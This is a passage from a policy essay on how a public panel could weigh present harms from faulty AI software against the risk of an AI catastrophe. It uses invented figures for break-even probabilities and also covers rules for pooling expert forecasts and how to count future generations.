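The private lists protect against availability. A panel that starts with the Hugging Face break-in, or with the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, may spend the day discussing variations of that case. The panel should also include people from both fields, because they are less likely to overlook the same dangers.

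Separating probability, size and reducibility makes probability neglect and scope neglect easier to notice. A member who gives the same answer for 10,000 deaths and for 8 billion can see on paper that the answers match. Reducibility, which is how much of a risk a given sum of money would remove, is the part people most often leave out.

Members should settle the weights before they see the result, because they may be tempted to adjust them until their preferred risk ranks first. They should also describe each option twice, once by what it would save and once by what would still be lost. Roy-Stang and Davies cite an experiment in which 72% of people chose a treatment that would save 200 of 600 patients, but only 22% chose the same treatment when they read that 400 would die. They found no proven remedy for this effect, but showing both descriptions together is at least fair to each side.

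Nobody seems to have tested these six steps together, or on AI risks. The evidence for them comes from the separate experiments and from risks that are easier to measure.

### An example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. They measure harm in healthy years. A year of life in full health counts as one healthy year, and a year of illness counts as part of one.

Suppose the public will lose 500,000 healthy years over the next five years because of a faulty type of software. For example, 5 million people could each lose about five weeks of health to debt, stress or missed treatment. Spending $100 million would reduce the harm by 10%, saving 50,000 healthy years.

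Suppose an AI catastrophe also has probability *p* of happening in the same five years. The catastrophe would cause the loss of 40 million healthy years, for instance by killing a million people who each had 40 healthy years left. The same $100 million would cut *p* by 2% of its value, so a 5% chance would become 4.9%. The spending would save an expected 2% × *p* × 40 million, or 800,000 × *p*, healthy years.

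The break-even probability is the value of *p* at which the two ways of spending the money do equal good:

800,000 × *p* = 50,000, so *p* = 6.25%

If *p*, the chance of catastrophe, is 5%, spending on the catastrophe saves 40,000 healthy years, and the money should go to the faulty software instead. At 10%, it saves 80,000 and is the better choice. The panel only needs to know whether *p* is above or below 6.25%.

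Other assumptions give other break-even probabilities:

| Assumption | Healthy years saved from present harm | Healthy years saved from catastrophe | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 50,000 | 800,000 × *p* | 6.25% |
| The money cuts *p* by 10% of its value | 50,000 | 4,000,000 × *p* | 1.25% |
| Catastrophic deaths count triple | 50,000 | 2,400,000 × *p* | 2.1% |
| Unfairly distributed harm counts double | 100,000 | 800,000 × *p* | 12.5% |
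| Both of these weights | 100,000 | 2,400,000 × *p* | 4.2% |
| The catastrophe is human extinction | 50,000 | 6,400,000,000 × *p* | 0.0008% |

The break-even probability depends heavily on how much the money can reduce the risk. If the money cuts the chance of catastrophe by 10% of its value instead of 2%, the break-even probability falls to a fifth of what it was. If the money cuts it by less than 0.125% of its value, the present harm should come first even if the catastrophe would otherwise be certain. People who argue only about the probability of catastrophe therefore ignore a factor that could matter just as much.

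The weights are value judgments, so no experiment can show that they are correct. Someone might triple the weight on catastrophic deaths because losing a million people at once could destroy a whole society, or double the weight on the software's harm because it falls on poor families who never agreed to it. The 12.5% figure holds only if all of the harm is unfair in this way. If only half of it is, the break-even probability is about 9.4%.

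The last row assumes that 8 billion people would each lose 40 healthy years. Defining catastrophe as extinction rather than a million deaths lowers the break-even probability by a factor of 8,000, to about 1 in 128,000. No plausible weight for fairness comes close to offsetting that. Two people who define "catastrophe" differently could recommend opposite policies even if they agree on everything else.

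The calculation also covers only the next $100 million. If the first grants pay for the most effective work, later ones will do less good, so a government with $1 billion might sensibly divide it between the two risks. It would need to repeat the calculation as it spent the money.

### When two experts disagree

Suppose the panel asks two experts for *p*, and one says 0.1% and the other 20%. The two groups in Rosenberg's adversarial collaboration ended about this far apart, although they were forecasting a worse outcome over a much longer period.

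The simple average of the two answers is about 10%, which is above the break-even probability of 6.25%. The money therefore goes to preventing the catastrophe, which saves about 80,000 healthy years.

Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 0.1% becomes 1 to 999 and 20% becomes 1 to 4. Multiplying the two odds and taking the square root gives about 0.0158, which converts back to a probability of about 1.6%, below 6.25%. At that probability, spending on the catastrophe would save only about 12,500 healthy years, about a quarter of what spending on the present harm would save.

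The experts have not changed their minds, and the money would have the same effect. The decision depends entirely on the pooling rule, the formula that combines the experts' answers.

The simple average makes sense if one expert has the right picture of how AI will develop and the panel can't tell which. The answer is then equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, which averages to about 10%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts have the same picture but each has misjudged the odds by some random factor, because errors in opposite directions then tend to cancel out.

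Both rules can give poor results. The simple average is barely affected by how low the lower estimate is. If the first expert had said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the average would still be about 10%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.6% to 0.05%. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts said.

Studies of the AI dispute have traced most of the disagreement about extinction to different beliefs about cause and effect. This resembles the case where one of two accounts is right, so it slightly favours the simple average. But the panel doesn't have to trust both experts equally. Under this rule, preventing the catastrophe deserves the money if there is at least a 31% chance that the more worried expert is right. Panel members can debate whether the chance is that high by looking at the experts' reasons and past forecasts, which is easier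 than debating formulas.

The choice of pooling rule doesn't always change the decision. If the money could cut *p* by 10% of its value, the break-even probability would be 1.25%, and the panel would spend on the catastrophe under either rule. If unfair harm counted double instead, the break-even probability would be 12.5%, and the panel would spend on the present harm under either rule. The panel should choose its rule before it sees any estimates and then report whether the other rule would have changed the decision.

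### Numbers that look too exact

A figure like 6.25% comes from several guesses, though it can look like a measurement. If the $100 million might cut the chance of catastrophe by anywhere from 0.5% to 10% of its current value, the break-even probability could be anywhere from 25% down to 1.25%. The two experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 20%. These ranges are too wide for the calculation to determine which risk should come first.

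A panel that reaches this point should say so and publish the ranges. It has still learned which assumptions matter, and it could spend some of the money investigating them. Two months of debate hardly changed the views of the people in Rosenberg's project, so research into what reduces the risk might be a better use of that money than another survey of experts.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that no one can estimate *p* without a base rate. Using a break-even probability partly answers them, because people then only have to judge whether *p* exceeds one threshold. But calculating that threshold still requires figures for the size of the catastrophe and for reducibility, and both are speculative. People who distrust those figures could limit the calculation to cases where no single policy helps with both risks.

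### Harms with no common unit

Healthy years are a poor measure of discrimination. Someone rejected by a hiring program because of their race has been wronged even if their health is perfect. Konisky found that many of the later environmental projects had difficulty merging their rankings for health, ecosystems and quality of life because the three have no common unit.

One solution is to keep the measures separate and check whether they favor different options. If one option does better on all of them, the panel doesn't need to convert between them. Otherwise, it can work out what conversion rate would change the decision.

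Suppose *p* is 10%, so that spending on the catastrophe saves 30,000 more healthy years than spending on the software. Suppose also that fixing the software would correct 200,000 wrongful decisions. The software should come first if correcting one such decision is worth more than 0.15 healthy years, or about eight weeks, not counting its effects on health. People may find it odd to weigh wrongful decisions against healthy years, but any choice between the two options does so implicitly.

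Some people will refuse to make the exchange, with good reason. The law treats freedom from discrimination as a right, and a government can't justify violating it by showing that the money did more good elsewhere. A reasonable compromise is to meet legal duties first and compare risks only when deciding how to spend what is left. This would protect people harmed by a government's own software better than people harmed by the software of a private company abroad.

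### Who sets the weights

Experts on AI have no special authority on how much fairness matters. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, argue in *Deliberation* that understanding a risk takes both analysis and discussion. Konisky thinks public input is particularly important in ranking risks, because the data are too uncertain to settle the order and the remaining choices involve values.

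The public's priorities may already consist largely of such values. In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman (2014) examined how Americans rank 100 public risks and argues that their priorities mainly reflect judgements about the victims. Many other scholars think people's priorities differ from the actual dangers because people misjudge the size of the risks. If Friedman is right, giving people better figures about AI would change their rankings less than either side hopes.

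Prejudice could distort the weights a panel gives to harms suffered by different groups, which is a reason to make those weights public. People might give less weight to harm suffered by benefit claimants because they look down on claimants, and the panel could do the same without noticing. If the panel has to publish that it counts a claimant's year of healthy life as half of another person's, others can demand a justification.

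It would be sensible for specialists to estimate how probable each risk is and how far it can be reduced, while a separate group sets the weights. That group should include both people who have dealt with faulty systems and people who have only paid for them. Neither AI companies nor organisations that would receive the money should choose its members. The two tasks can't be fully separated, because choosing to measure harm in healthy years is a value judgement.

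### People who do not exist yet

The EPA's scientific advisers warned in 1990 that standard economic analysis did not deal adequately with fairness between generations. This problem matters a great deal for extinction but hardly affects the original example, in which a million people die and humanity survives.

If 8 billion people would otherwise be alive throughout the next 1,000 years, extinction would eliminate 8 trillion years of life instead of 320 billion, and the break-even probability would fall from about 1 in 128,000 to about 1 in 3.2 million. Economists often discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they come. At a rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% of one today, and one five centuries from now counts for almost nothing.

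Discounting is easy to defend for money, since people can invest it and have more later, but it is harder to justify counting someone's life for less because they are born later. Some people, though, deny that those who never come into existence lose anything, and would count only people alive now. Philosophers have not settled whether to count future people, and a panel on AI risk won't either, but it can show the result with and without them.

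For extinction, leaving them out makes less difference to the decision than one might expect. Even 1 in 128,000 is far below most published estimates of the risk, so the question becomes whether the money would achieve anything. If the chance of extinction is 0.1%, the $100 million would have to cut that chance by only 0.016% of its value to do as much good as fixing the software. No one could measure a change that small, and a grant applicant could easily promise it. A government that relies on this calculation should therefore ask applicants which failure their work would prevent, and have outside experts check whether the answer is plausible.
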